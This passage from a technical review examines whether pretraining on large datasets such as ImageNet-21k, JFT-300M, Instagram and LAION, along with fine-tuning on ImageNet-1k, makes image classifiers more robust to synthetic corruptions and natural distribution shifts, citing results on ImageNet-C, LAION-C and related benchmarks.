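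Higher clean accuracy predicts the whole gain from the data. At the slope of 1.25 found for ResNets in the previous section, a rise in clean accuracy from 79.2% to 84.5% would raise accuracy on corrupted images from 56.0% to 66.6%, close to the actual 66.5%. For AugReg, the same calculation predicts 64.0%, which leaves 2.5 points unexplained. The recipe, unlike the data, therefore seems to add a little robustness beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

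The 8.2 points may not all come from AugReg. Steiner and colleagues found that with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, AugReg lowered the clean accuracy of all but the largest networks. It helped more of them after 300 passes, so the network with AugReg may also have trained for longer than the one without.

The plain ImageNet-21k network is also a weak example of its kind. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 65.8% accuracy on corrupted images for a ViT-B/16 that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet-21k with their older recipe. Its clean accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 81.8% for the plain network, perhaps because of a higher input resolution. AugReg would have almost no advantage over this older network, although the comparison is inexact because Bhojanapalli and colleagues used a version of ImageNet-C with four extra corruption types.

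Hwang and colleagues say the ImageNet-21k network with AugReg scores high because AugReg includes some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as brightness and contrast. This overlap can explain only a small part of the 8.2-point gain. If accuracy on the other 13 corruption types had not improved, accuracy on brightness and contrast would have had to rise by an average of about 61 points. That is far more than is possible on brightness, one of the mildest corruptions. AugReg also raised accuracy by 9.5 points on ImageNet-R and by 10.8 on ImageNet-Drawing, a set of pictures converted to look like drawings, so its benefit is not specific to corruptions.

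Steiner and colleagues estimate that well-chosen AugReg (augmentation and regularization) improves clean accuracy about as much as training on ten times more data. Their best networks trained on ImageNet-1k with AugReg roughly matched the same networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k without it. With AugReg and longer training, networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat earlier ones pretrained on JFT-300M. They did not test on ImageNet-C.

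One of their experiments suggests that extra data has a benefit that augmentation does not provide. They gave networks the same total amount of training on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-1k differed little, but the ImageNet-21k networks were significantly better after fine-tuning on 19 other tasks, including some that use satellite images or require estimating distances. More varied data can therefore produce more general features even when accuracy on the ImageNet validation set barely changes.

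### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used images from JFT-300M but ignored their labels. They trained a teacher network on ImageNet-1k and used it to predict the class of each JFT image. They then trained a student network of the same size or larger on both the labelled ImageNet images and the JFT images with their predicted classes.

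The "noise" in the method's name refers to RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth, which Xie and colleagues applied only to the student. The teacher made its predictions from unaltered images, so the student learned to match those predictions when given distorted versions of the images. The student then became the next teacher, and the researchers repeated the process until they had trained three students.

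This is self-training rather than pretraining, because there is no separate first stage with its own classes and every extra image receives one of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k labels. Xie and colleagues also tried pretraining on the teacher's labels and then fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. For four small networks, clean accuracy was 0.4 to 0.5 points lower with this approach than with training on both sets together.

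Their largest network was EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network with 480 million weights. The table compares it with the largest Instagram network.

| Network | Extra images | Resolution | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d WSL | Instagram, with hashtags | 224 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | None | 224 | 47.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | JFT, without labels | 224 | 30.0 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | None | 299 | 42.5 |
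| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | JFT, without labels | 299 | 28.3 |

Noisy Student lowered the mCE by 17.5 points at 224 pixels. Its scores are better than the best pretrained CAFormer's 30.8. Even without extra images, EfficientNet-L2 came within 2 points of the Instagram network at 224 pixels and beat it at 299. A strong architecture trained with RandAugment can therefore provide most of the robustness that an older network gained from 940 million Instagram images.

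RandAugment cannot by itself explain the 17.5-point improvement, because the EfficientNet-L2 trained without extra images used it too. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.5% to 88.4%. Based on the trend lines in the previous section, this would raise accuracy on corrupted images by 7 to 8 points, but it rose by 13.9 points at 224 pixels. The estimate is rough because Xie and colleagues measured clean accuracy at a higher resolution.

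To test how much the noise matters, they removed it for the unlabelled images but kept it for the labelled ones. They used a smaller network, EfficientNet-B5, as both teacher and student, and reported only clean accuracy.

| Training of EfficientNet-B5 | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, for comparison | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noisy Student | 83.9% | 85.1% |
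| Without augmentation of unlabelled images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Without any noise on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| With noise for the teacher as well | 83.7% | 84.4% |

Noisy Student raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points with 130 million images, but by only 0.3 points without the noise. With 1.3 million images, removing the noise eliminated the gain. Most of the benefit for clean accuracy depends on combining extra images with noise. The same may be true for corrupted images, where learning to ignore distortions should matter even more. However, the researchers did not repeat the ablation on ImageNet-C.

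Xie and colleagues also note that both their networks and the WSL models were trained with changes in brightness and contrast. In the matched ResNeXt-101 pair, contrast was the corruption that improved most after Instagram pretraining. However, when the brightness and contrast corruptions are excluded, the average drop in corruption error only shrinks from 14.9 to 14.3 points. Direct overlap between the augmentation and the test therefore explains very little of the Instagram result.

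### Corrupted photographs in the pretraining data

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) defines corruption robustness as accuracy on corruptions that are absent from the training data. Pretraining data from the web may not meet this condition, because web photographs can be out of focus, grainy or heavily compressed, and many have passed through filters that change their colours and contrast. A network trained on them could do well on ImageNet-C's corruptions because it has already seen similar ones.

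In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this argument about LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web images. They searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital defects. This shows that the dataset contains such pictures, but not how common they are.

They also created a benchmark, LAION-C, with distortions that they expected to be rare on the web. They measured how far LAION-C and ImageNet-C are from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of the features that a network extracts from two sets of images. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C, so LAION-C is less like LAION. But without a figure for the original ImageNet photographs, it is unclear how much of either distance comes from the distortions.

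JFT-300M and the Instagram collection might contain as many degraded photographs as LAION, but outsiders cannot check. Hendrycks and colleagues encountered the same problem with the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. Instagram pretraining reduced ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, whereas ImageNet-21k pretraining reduced ResNet-50's only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Exposure is an obvious explanation for this difference, because artistic renditions are common on Instagram and the collectors of ImageNet tried to exclude them.

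On ImageNet-C, by contrast, both datasets helped substantially. Exposure to corrupted images in training could explain this only if ImageNet-21k also contains many degraded photographs, which is possible because its pictures come from the web too.

The pattern across corruption types does not fit the exposure hypothesis well either. Blur is one of the most common faults in ordinary photographs, so exposure should help with it more than with most corruptions, but both pretrained networks did only about as well on blur as their clean accuracy predicts. The Instagram network did unexpectedly well on weather corruptions, which fits the hypothesis better because that group includes brightness and fog, and photo filters often brighten a picture or reduce its contrast.

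Hwang and colleagues' results with captioned web images also suggest that exposure to corrupted images during pretraining does not have a large effect. LAION-2B has about 150 times as many images as ImageNet-21k and is much less filtered. On both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the network pretrained on LAION-2B was 12 points more accurate than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k with AugReg, but on ImageNet-C it was 3.5 points less accurate. However, fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k may have removed some of the robustness to corruptions that LAION-2B provided.

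### LAION-C

LAION-C has six distortions, each at five levels of intensity:

- mosaic: small photographs of similar average colour replace the tiles of the picture
- glitched: parts of the picture move sideways, and the colour channels separate
- vertical lines: short coloured line segments replace the picture's details
- geometric shapes: squares, circles and stars cover much of the picture
- stickers: small patches from other photographs cover much of the picture
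- luminance checkerboard: alternating squares become much lighter or darker

Li and colleagues applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, producing 131,040 test images. They grouped the ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the same test. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

They evaluated 58 vision models and give individual scores for 16 of them, as well as for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose AI models from 2024. The table shows some of these scores. ImageNet-12k is a subset of ImageNet-21k with roughly 12,000 classes.

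| Network | Training before ImageNet-1k | Clean accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, giant | Filling in hidden patches of 30 million images, then ImageNet-21k labels | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 400 million captioned images, then ImageNet-12k labels | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| ViT-H/14, CLIP | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, CLIP | LAION-2B captions | 88.6% | 54.8% |
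| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | ImageNet-21k labels | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | LAION-2B captions, then ImageNet-12k labels | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | None | 82.3% | 33.2% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 19.9% |

Of the networks with individual LAION-C scores, only ViT-B/16 with AugReg had purely supervised pretraining. EVA and several CLIP networks also learned from ImageNet labels, but only after a much larger training stage without class labels. No network pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram hashtags has an individual score, although the full list of models includes one pretrained on hashtags, a RegNetY.

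The supervised ViT-B/16 did about as well as the average human participant (47.0%). It scored 14 to 28 points higher than the six networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, which scored between 19.2% and 33.2%. It also beat two CLIP networks trained on about 2 billion web images. These distortions are probably as rare in ImageNet-21k as in LAION, so exposure to them cannot easily explain some of the ViT-B/16's robustness.

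The source of that robustness is less clear. All six networks without pretraining are convolutional and have lower clean accuracy, and there is no score for a vision transformer trained with labels on ImageNet-1k alone. The closest match is BEiTv2-B, which first learned from unlabelled ImageNet-1k images. It has almost the same clean accuracy as the ViT-B/16 (85.6%) but scored 42.2% on LAION-C, about 5 points lower. The difference comes entirely from the geometric shapes, on which BEiTv2-B scored only 11.4%, since both networks average about 48% on the other five distortions. However, BEiTv2-B may not be a suitable baseline, because the paper also describes it as trained on ImageNet-21k labels, although the model's name doesn't indicate this.

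Among the 40 networks with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, rankings on the two benchmarks agreed moderately well. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of networks were in the same order on both. If the differences on ImageNet-C were mostly due to familiarity with its corruptions, the agreement should be weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that the best networks have become better at handling unexpected input as well as familiar distortions.

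They also tested the effect of exposure by fine-tuning a ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. This was an extreme case, because the last stage of training used the exact test distortions on the same 16 broad classes. Occasional blurred photographs during pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, would presumably have a much weaker effect.

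### Real blurry photographs

ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered ResNet-50's error by about 4 points, to 54.8%, on Real Blurry Images, a set of Flickr photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. The gain on simulated blur is therefore not just an artefact of the software that produces ImageNet-C.

This test cannot separate the effect of exposure to blur from that of better features, because the web photographs used for training could have included real blur. Other methods achieved the same improvement without extra photographs. The error was 54.4% for ResNet-50 with AugMix, 54.3% for the larger ResNet-152, and 51.7% for ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix. Because the test has 1,000 pictures, each error rate has a margin of about ±3 points, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods.

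### ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC

Wang and colleagues tested networks on two further sets of corrupted ImageNet pictures and calculated an mCE for each set relative to AlexNet. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C, such as concentric waves, checkerboards and sparkles. ImageNet-3DCC is more realistic. It uses the scene's three-dimensional layout for effects such as fog and focus blur, and also includes low-light noise, camera flash and video compression.

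If pretrained networks do well on ImageNet-C because they were trained on its corruptions, they should do worse on ImageNet-C-bar, whose patterns are rare in photographs. The table shows the average mCE on each of the newer sets minus the average on ImageNet-C, so a positive number means a worse score.

| Networks | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| 24 trained only on ImageNet-1k | −0.9 | −0.1 |
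| 12 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −1.8 | +2.6 |
| 10 CLIP networks pretrained on captioned web images | −1.8 | +2.3 |

Both groups of pretrained networks did slightly better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so they show no sign of depending on familiar corruptions. They did worse on ImageNet-3DCC, although its corruptions are closer to the faults of real photographs. If the gains came from exposure to web photographs, the networks should have done worse on ImageNet-C-bar and better on ImageNet-3DCC. However, the groups contain different architectures, and several transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k show the same pattern.

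Five pairs of CLIP networks provide a closer comparison. Both networks in each pair were trained on the same captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, but one was also trained on the labelled images of ImageNet-12k between these two stages. The extra stage lowered the mCE in every pair on every test, by an average of 4.8 points on ImageNet-C, 3.1 on ImageNet-3DCC and 2.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, while clean accuracy rose by only about half a point.

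Extra labelled data helped even with unusual corruptions, but less than half as much as on ImageNet-C. The larger gain on ImageNet-C could come from similar corruptions in the training images, or from augmentations in the extra training stage that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining datasets do not always make networks more robust and the improvements do not justify the cost. Part of their evidence is a BiT ResNet-50 distilled from a much larger BiT ResNet-152. It had a lower mCE on all three tests than the networks its developers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned in the usual way.

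| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50, distilled | 26 | 82.8% | 52.8 | 50.2 | 54.5 |
| BiT ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 26 | 73.6% | 70.6 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| BiT ResNet-101, fine-tuned | 45 | 76.0% | 63.5 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| BiT ResNet-152, fine-tuned | 937 | 78.3% | 58.9 | 61.4 | 64.0 |

The comparison is unfair to the fine-tuned networks, which have unusually low clean accuracy. Kolesnikov and colleagues reported 85.4% for their largest BiT-M network, which has about the same number of weights as the ResNet-152 here. A lower input resolution may explain the fine-tuned networks' low accuracy. The distilled network's advantage on corrupted images could simply reflect its much higher clean accuracy.

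The distilled network may still help show whether exposure to corrupted training images explains the gains. In this kind of distillation, the student often sees only the ImageNet-1k images and learns from the larger dataset through the teacher's predictions. If that was the case here, the student became more robust without seeing any corrupted photographs from ImageNet-21k.

A similar problem affects the survey's comparison of pretraining datasets. Its ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an mCE of 61.8, much worse than the 50.3 of one pretrained on LAION-2B. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite order when the ImageNet-21k network used AugReg. Their ImageNet-21k network has a clean accuracy of 84.5%, compared with only 78.0% for the survey's, so the ranking of the two datasets depends heavily on which released network is used for each.

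### Separating exposure from better features

The most direct test would be to change the number of corrupted photographs in a pretraining dataset and keep everything else the same. ImageNet-21k is suitable because it is public. Researchers could train a detector to find blurred, noisy, foggy or heavily compressed pictures, then replace them with clear pictures of the same classes. They would pretrain one network on the original dataset and another on the cleaned version, using the same recipe and number of steps, and fine-tune both on ImageNet-1k. Comparing both with a third network pretrained on ImageNet-1k would show how much of the original gain remains after cleaning.

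If the gains come from exposure to corrupted training images, removing those images from the dataset should eliminate most of the gain on ImageNet-C but leave the gains on LAION-C and ImageNet-C-bar intact. If pretraining mainly produces better features, the gains on all three should survive. Removing only one kind of corruption, such as blur, would be more informative, because if exposure is responsible, accuracy should fall on blurred images and change little elsewhere. The experiment would need both small and large networks, since they benefit very differently from extra data.

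A test that needs less compute would use existing pairs of networks, such as the ConvFormer and CAFormer pairs that Yu and colleagues trained with and without ImageNet-21k. Testing these on LAION-C and ImageNet-C-bar would show whether the gains extend to unfamiliar distortions when the architecture is the same. The training recipes would still differ, so a gain could come from longer training or different regularization.

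## Does fine-tuning on ImageNet remove what pretraining gave?

Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k seems to remove some of the robustness that pretraining gives, but it did not lower accuracy on corrupted images in the cases measured. In four image-text networks scored before and after fine-tuning, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 16 to 24 percentage points, which was 7 to 12 points less than expected from the rise in clean accuracy.

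No published study appears to make the same comparison for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, JFT-300M or Instagram hashtags. The best evidence about JFT-300M comes from natural distribution shifts, where effective robustness (accuracy above the trend line for standard networks) shrinks during fine-tuning, although accuracy itself usually rises.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned BiT ResNets of three sizes, all pretrained on JFT-300M, on ImageNet-1k and tested them on ImageNetV2 after every epoch. They also tested the largest, R152x4, on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied poses, viewpoints and settings.

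As the pretrained network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, its effective robustness rose from near zero to a peak and then declined. By the end of training, none remained on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The researchers do not know why these test sets differ. A BiT ResNet trained from random weights had no effective robustness at any stage, so the peak depends on pretraining.

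As effective robustness declined, accuracy on the shifted images kept rising, but more slowly than the trend line predicts from clean accuracy. Stopping fine-tuning at the peak would therefore give a network with more effective robustness but lower accuracy on both clean and shifted images.

The peak is partly a result of how effective robustness is defined. For ImageNetV2, the trend line is approximately

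$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 0.92\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.49$$

A network that was equally accurate on both test sets would have an effective robustness of about 5 points at 20% clean accuracy, 13 points at 60 to 70%, and 10 points at 85%. Effective robustness therefore has the most room to grow in the middle of that range. When Andreassen and colleagues divided each network's effective robustness by the equal-accuracy value for its clean accuracy, the peak disappeared and the ratio mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning does reduce effective robustness, but the earlier rise comes largely from how effective robustness is defined.

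### Synthetic corruptions

Andreassen and colleagues left out synthetic corruptions, partly because they considered natural shifts more realistic. Their study therefore does not show that robustness to corruptions vanishes during fine-tuning.

Some of the robustness gained from pretraining may survive fine-tuning, since Taori and colleagues tested a fine-tuned ResNet-101 that had been pretrained on JFT-300M, and it was still above the trend line on corrupted images. Without a score from before fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of its advantage was lost.

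### Effects of network size and pretraining data

Larger networks had higher peaks. On ImageNetV2, the peak rose with each step from R50x1 to R101x3 and R152x4.

To study the effect of the amount of pretraining data, Andreassen and colleagues took R101x3 networks pretrained on different random fractions of JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on a smaller task, classifying the small images of CIFAR-10. The shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The peak rose with the number of pretraining images up to 32 million and then levelled off. They suspect that it stopped rising because every network was pretrained for the same number of steps, which was too few to make full use of the larger fractions.

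The choice of pretraining dataset had a similar effect. For R101x3 and R152x4, the peak on CIFAR-10.1 was lowest after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and highest after JFT-300M. For R50x1, however, the peak was highest after ImageNet-1k.

Two versions of BiT-M had the same ImageNet-21k pretraining, but one was also fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k before both were trained on CIFAR-10. The extra stage lowered the peak by about 1 point. Fine-tuning on a smaller, less varied dataset can therefore reduce the benefit of pretraining on a larger one, even when the model is later trained on another task.

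Networks at their peak also make unusual predictions. All the standard networks in the comparison mislabeled the same 4.8% of ImageNet validation images. At its peak, the R152x4 network labeled 10% of these correctly, or 237 images from 198 classes. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern. By the end of fine-tuning, the network's mistakes were much closer to those of standard networks.

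### JFT networks without fine-tuning

A network pretrained on JFT-300M can classify ImageNet images without fine-tuning if someone matches the two sets of classes by hand. The network predicts a JFT class, which is then converted into the matching ImageNet class. This is called zero-shot classification because the network was not trained on any examples from the target dataset.

With such a map, a BiT network had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as the best zero-shot CLIP network, although its clean accuracy was about 5 points lower. Training on captions is therefore not necessary for this kind of robustness. CLIP also lost its effective robustness when researchers trained a new output layer for it on ImageNet-1k.

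Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report the accuracy of a ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. They matched 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT-300M classes and counted images from the other 27 as errors both before and after fine-tuning. Their test sets include ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

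| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (clean) | 72.9% | 85.4% | +12.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 66.1% | 77.6% | +11.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 57.0% | 62.8% | +5.8 |
| ObjectNet | 59.2% | 63.1% | +3.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.4% | 60.8% | +2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 85.9% | 84.9% | −1.0 |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy only on ImageNet-R, and only slightly. On ImageNetV2, accuracy rose by 11.5 points, but the accuracy predicted by the trend line rose more, from 60.4% to 75.8%, so effective robustness fell from about 6 points to 2.

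Much larger networks show the same pattern. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that fine-tuning JFT-pretrained transformers on ImageNet raised their accuracy on both ImageNet and ObjectNet, but more on ImageNet, so effective robustness decreased. The fine-tuned versions also used larger input images, which may account for part of the change.

### Attempts to keep effective robustness

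Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness while fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. One was a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into fine-tuning to keep the network from forgetting its earlier task. During fine-tuning, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 69% to 39% without the buffer but only to 63% with it. The buffer did not improve effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, so forgetting the pretraining task is unlikely to be the main cause of the lost robustness.

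They also kept the pretrained output layer by mapping the ten CIFAR-10 classes to ImageNet classes. This did not help, either alone or with a replay buffer, and neither did penalizing changes to the output layer's weights from their pretrained values.

Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones was meant to improve both, but it made no difference.

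None of these methods maintained high effective robustness at high clean accuracy. Later the same year, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which worked better on natural shifts.

### ImageNet-C before and after fine-tuning

The most direct evidence on corruptions comes from Hwang and colleagues, who list ImageNet-C accuracy for CLIP networks as zero-shot classifiers and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. In the table, "OpenAI" means OpenAI's 400 million captioned images.

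| Network and pretraining data | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 43.0% → 63.0% | 80.6% → 68.8% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 64.4% → 85.3% | 38.2% → 62.6% | 73.5% → 65.9% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 66.6% → 82.6% | 41.6% → 57.5% | 76.4% → 59.2% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 59.6% → 82.0% | 35.9% → 57.9% | 67.1% → 55.8% |

Fine-tuning made all four networks much more accurate on corrupted images (ImageNet-C) and much less accurate on renditions (ImageNet-R), so neither benchmark alone shows its full effect.

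Accuracy on ImageNet-C nevertheless rises less than the gain in clean accuracy predicts. The LAION-2B ViT-B/16 improved from 70.2% to 85.5% on clean images. Given the slope of 1.25 found earlier for ResNets, its accuracy on corrupted images should have risen from 43.0% to 70.4%, but it reached 63.0%. The other three networks fell short of their predicted scores by 10 to 12 points. By this estimate, effective robustness to corruptions falls during fine-tuning, as does effective robustness to natural shifts.

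The estimate is uncertain because fine-tuning also changed the method of classification. A zero-shot CLIP network turns each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the caption that best matches the picture. The fine-tuned network instead uses an output layer trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. A zero-shot classifier can fail on a clear picture because the class name is ambiguous. Such errors lower its clean accuracy, which lowers the accuracy that the trend line predicts on corrupted images, so the network looks more robust before fine-tuning than it is.

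The wording of the captions also affects zero-shot accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues measured a zero-shot clean accuracy of 68.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, about 4 points more than Hwang and colleagues did, possibly because Wortsman's group averaged several captions per class. Better captions would probably also raise the starting score on ImageNet-C, but not by enough to cancel a gain of 24 points.

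These results may not apply to networks pretrained on class labels. The JFT-300M network lost 1 point on ImageNet-R, compared with 8 to 17 for the CLIP networks. The fine-tuning settings may account for some of this difference. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and found that clean accuracy was almost the same but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points.

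### Why corruptions and renditions move in opposite directions

The most likely reason that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k helps more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R is the source of the test images. Fine-tuning teaches a network how ImageNet's photographs usually look and exactly what its class names cover. This knowledge still helps on ImageNet-C, which contains degraded ImageNet photographs, but it is less useful on ImageNet-R, where the pictures come from elsewhere and are mostly not photographs.

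Two other test sets support this explanation. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing consist of ImageNet validation photographs that software converted to look like cartoons or drawings. If the artistic style were the problem, fine-tuning should have lowered accuracy on these too. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two ViT-B/16 networks.

| Test set | Source of the images | LAION-2B | OpenAI |
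|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Altered validation photographs | +20.0 | +24.4 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | Altered validation photographs | +19.0 | +28.1 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | Altered validation photographs | +20.9 | +22.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected like the originals | +13.3 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Other photographs | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| ObjectNet | Other photographs | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | −0.7 | +6.6 |
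| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | −11.8 | −7.6 |

Accuracy rose by 19 to 28 points on every set made by altering validation photographs. It rose somewhat less on ImageNetV2 and changed by less than 7 points on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. The gains on photographs turned into drawings were therefore similar to those on corrupted photographs, unlike the changes on real sketches and paintings.

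The fine-tuning recipe may also have contributed. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports fine-tuning results for CLIP networks. Its ViT-B/32 scores nearly match those of Hwang and colleagues, so the networks are probably the same. The recipe included label smoothing, which penalizes overly confident predictions. If it also included augmentation that changes brightness, contrast or sharpness, fine-tuning would have prepared the networks directly for some corruptions. But such augmentation would not easily explain the equally large gains on cartoons and drawings.

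### A new classifier or different features?

A network can lose robustness during fine-tuning because its features change or because the new output layer uses them differently. Researchers can separate these causes by freezing the pretrained layers and training only the output layer. Wortsman and colleagues did this with OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

| Version of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | Average of five natural shifts |
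|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| New output layer, frozen features | 79.9% | 70.8% | 57.2% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 81.3% | 65.6% | 53.8% |

Training only the output layer, with the features frozen, accounted for more than half of the 12-point loss on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuning the other layers as well lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by another 5 points and raised clean accuracy by only 1.4 points. For the larger ViT-L/14, the output layer accounted for about 4 of the 9 points lost.

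In their BiT experiments, Andreassen and colleagues also trained only the output layer, except in the networks that started from random weights. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 vanished even though the features learned from JFT-300M did not change. The classifier trained on ImageNet-1k just made less use of what distinguished those features. The researchers also compared output-layer training with full fine-tuning for six networks on CIFAR-10 and found about the same effective robustness.

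Changing the type of classifier is only one possible cause of the lost robustness. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) introduced BASIC, an image-text network similar to CLIP. Its developers fine-tuned it on half of the ImageNet training images with a contrastive loss, the kind of objective such networks use in pretraining. According to Wortsman and colleagues, the largest version's accuracy on ImageNet-R still fell from 95.7% to 84.3%, while its clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5%. BASIC's developers suggest that ImageNet's labelled examples might themselves make networks less robust.

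### Corruptions along the fine-tuning path

No published study appears to have tracked ImageNet-C accuracy while an ImageNet-21k, JFT-300M or Instagram network was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Nor does any appear to have used ImageNet-C to compare full fine-tuning of these networks with training a classifier on their frozen features. Mahajan and colleagues made that comparison for the Instagram networks, but only on clean images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested many JFT-300M networks on ImageNet-C, but only after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues compared frozen features with full fine-tuning on other datasets, using networks that had already been trained on ImageNet-1k.

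One reason for the gap is that developers usually study and release such networks only after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, makes this point and encourages Mahajan and colleagues to test their Instagram networks without fine-tuning.

The closest experiment used CIFAR-10, which has smaller images than ImageNet. Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and regularly tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on clean images rose throughout, but at the three highest corruption severities, accuracy peaked in the early epochs and then fell. This was a drop in accuracy itself, whereas only effective robustness fell on ImageNetV2.

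Merlin and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned network still ignored the image changes that the pretrained network ignored. For a given layer, they altered a picture in a way that barely changed the pretrained network's features, then checked whether the fine-tuned network's features also stayed the same. If they changed, the layer had forgotten that insensitivity. Accuracy on corrupted images was higher when the amount of forgetting varied more between layers, with a correlation of 0.78 over the course of training. This relationship appeared with the training algorithm stochastic gradient descent but was not clear with another, Adam.

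It is uncertain whether ImageNet-C accuracy would follow the same path. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a large network can fit it quickly and then become too specialized. ImageNet-1k is about 25 times larger and much more similar to the pretraining data. The CLIP networks gained a lot of accuracy on ImageNet-C, but this was measured only before and after fine-tuning, so accuracy could have peaked partway through and then fallen somewhat.

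## What happens when the model is fine-tuned again on a small dataset?

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k usually loses a few percentage points of accuracy on corrupted images when it is fine-tuned again on a small dataset. Networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images or more can lose about 20 points, but the loss depends heavily on the training settings. Averaging the weights from before and after the second fine-tuning prevents the loss in ImageNet-21k networks, but the averaged network fits the new dataset less closely.

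### The ImageNet-RIB benchmark

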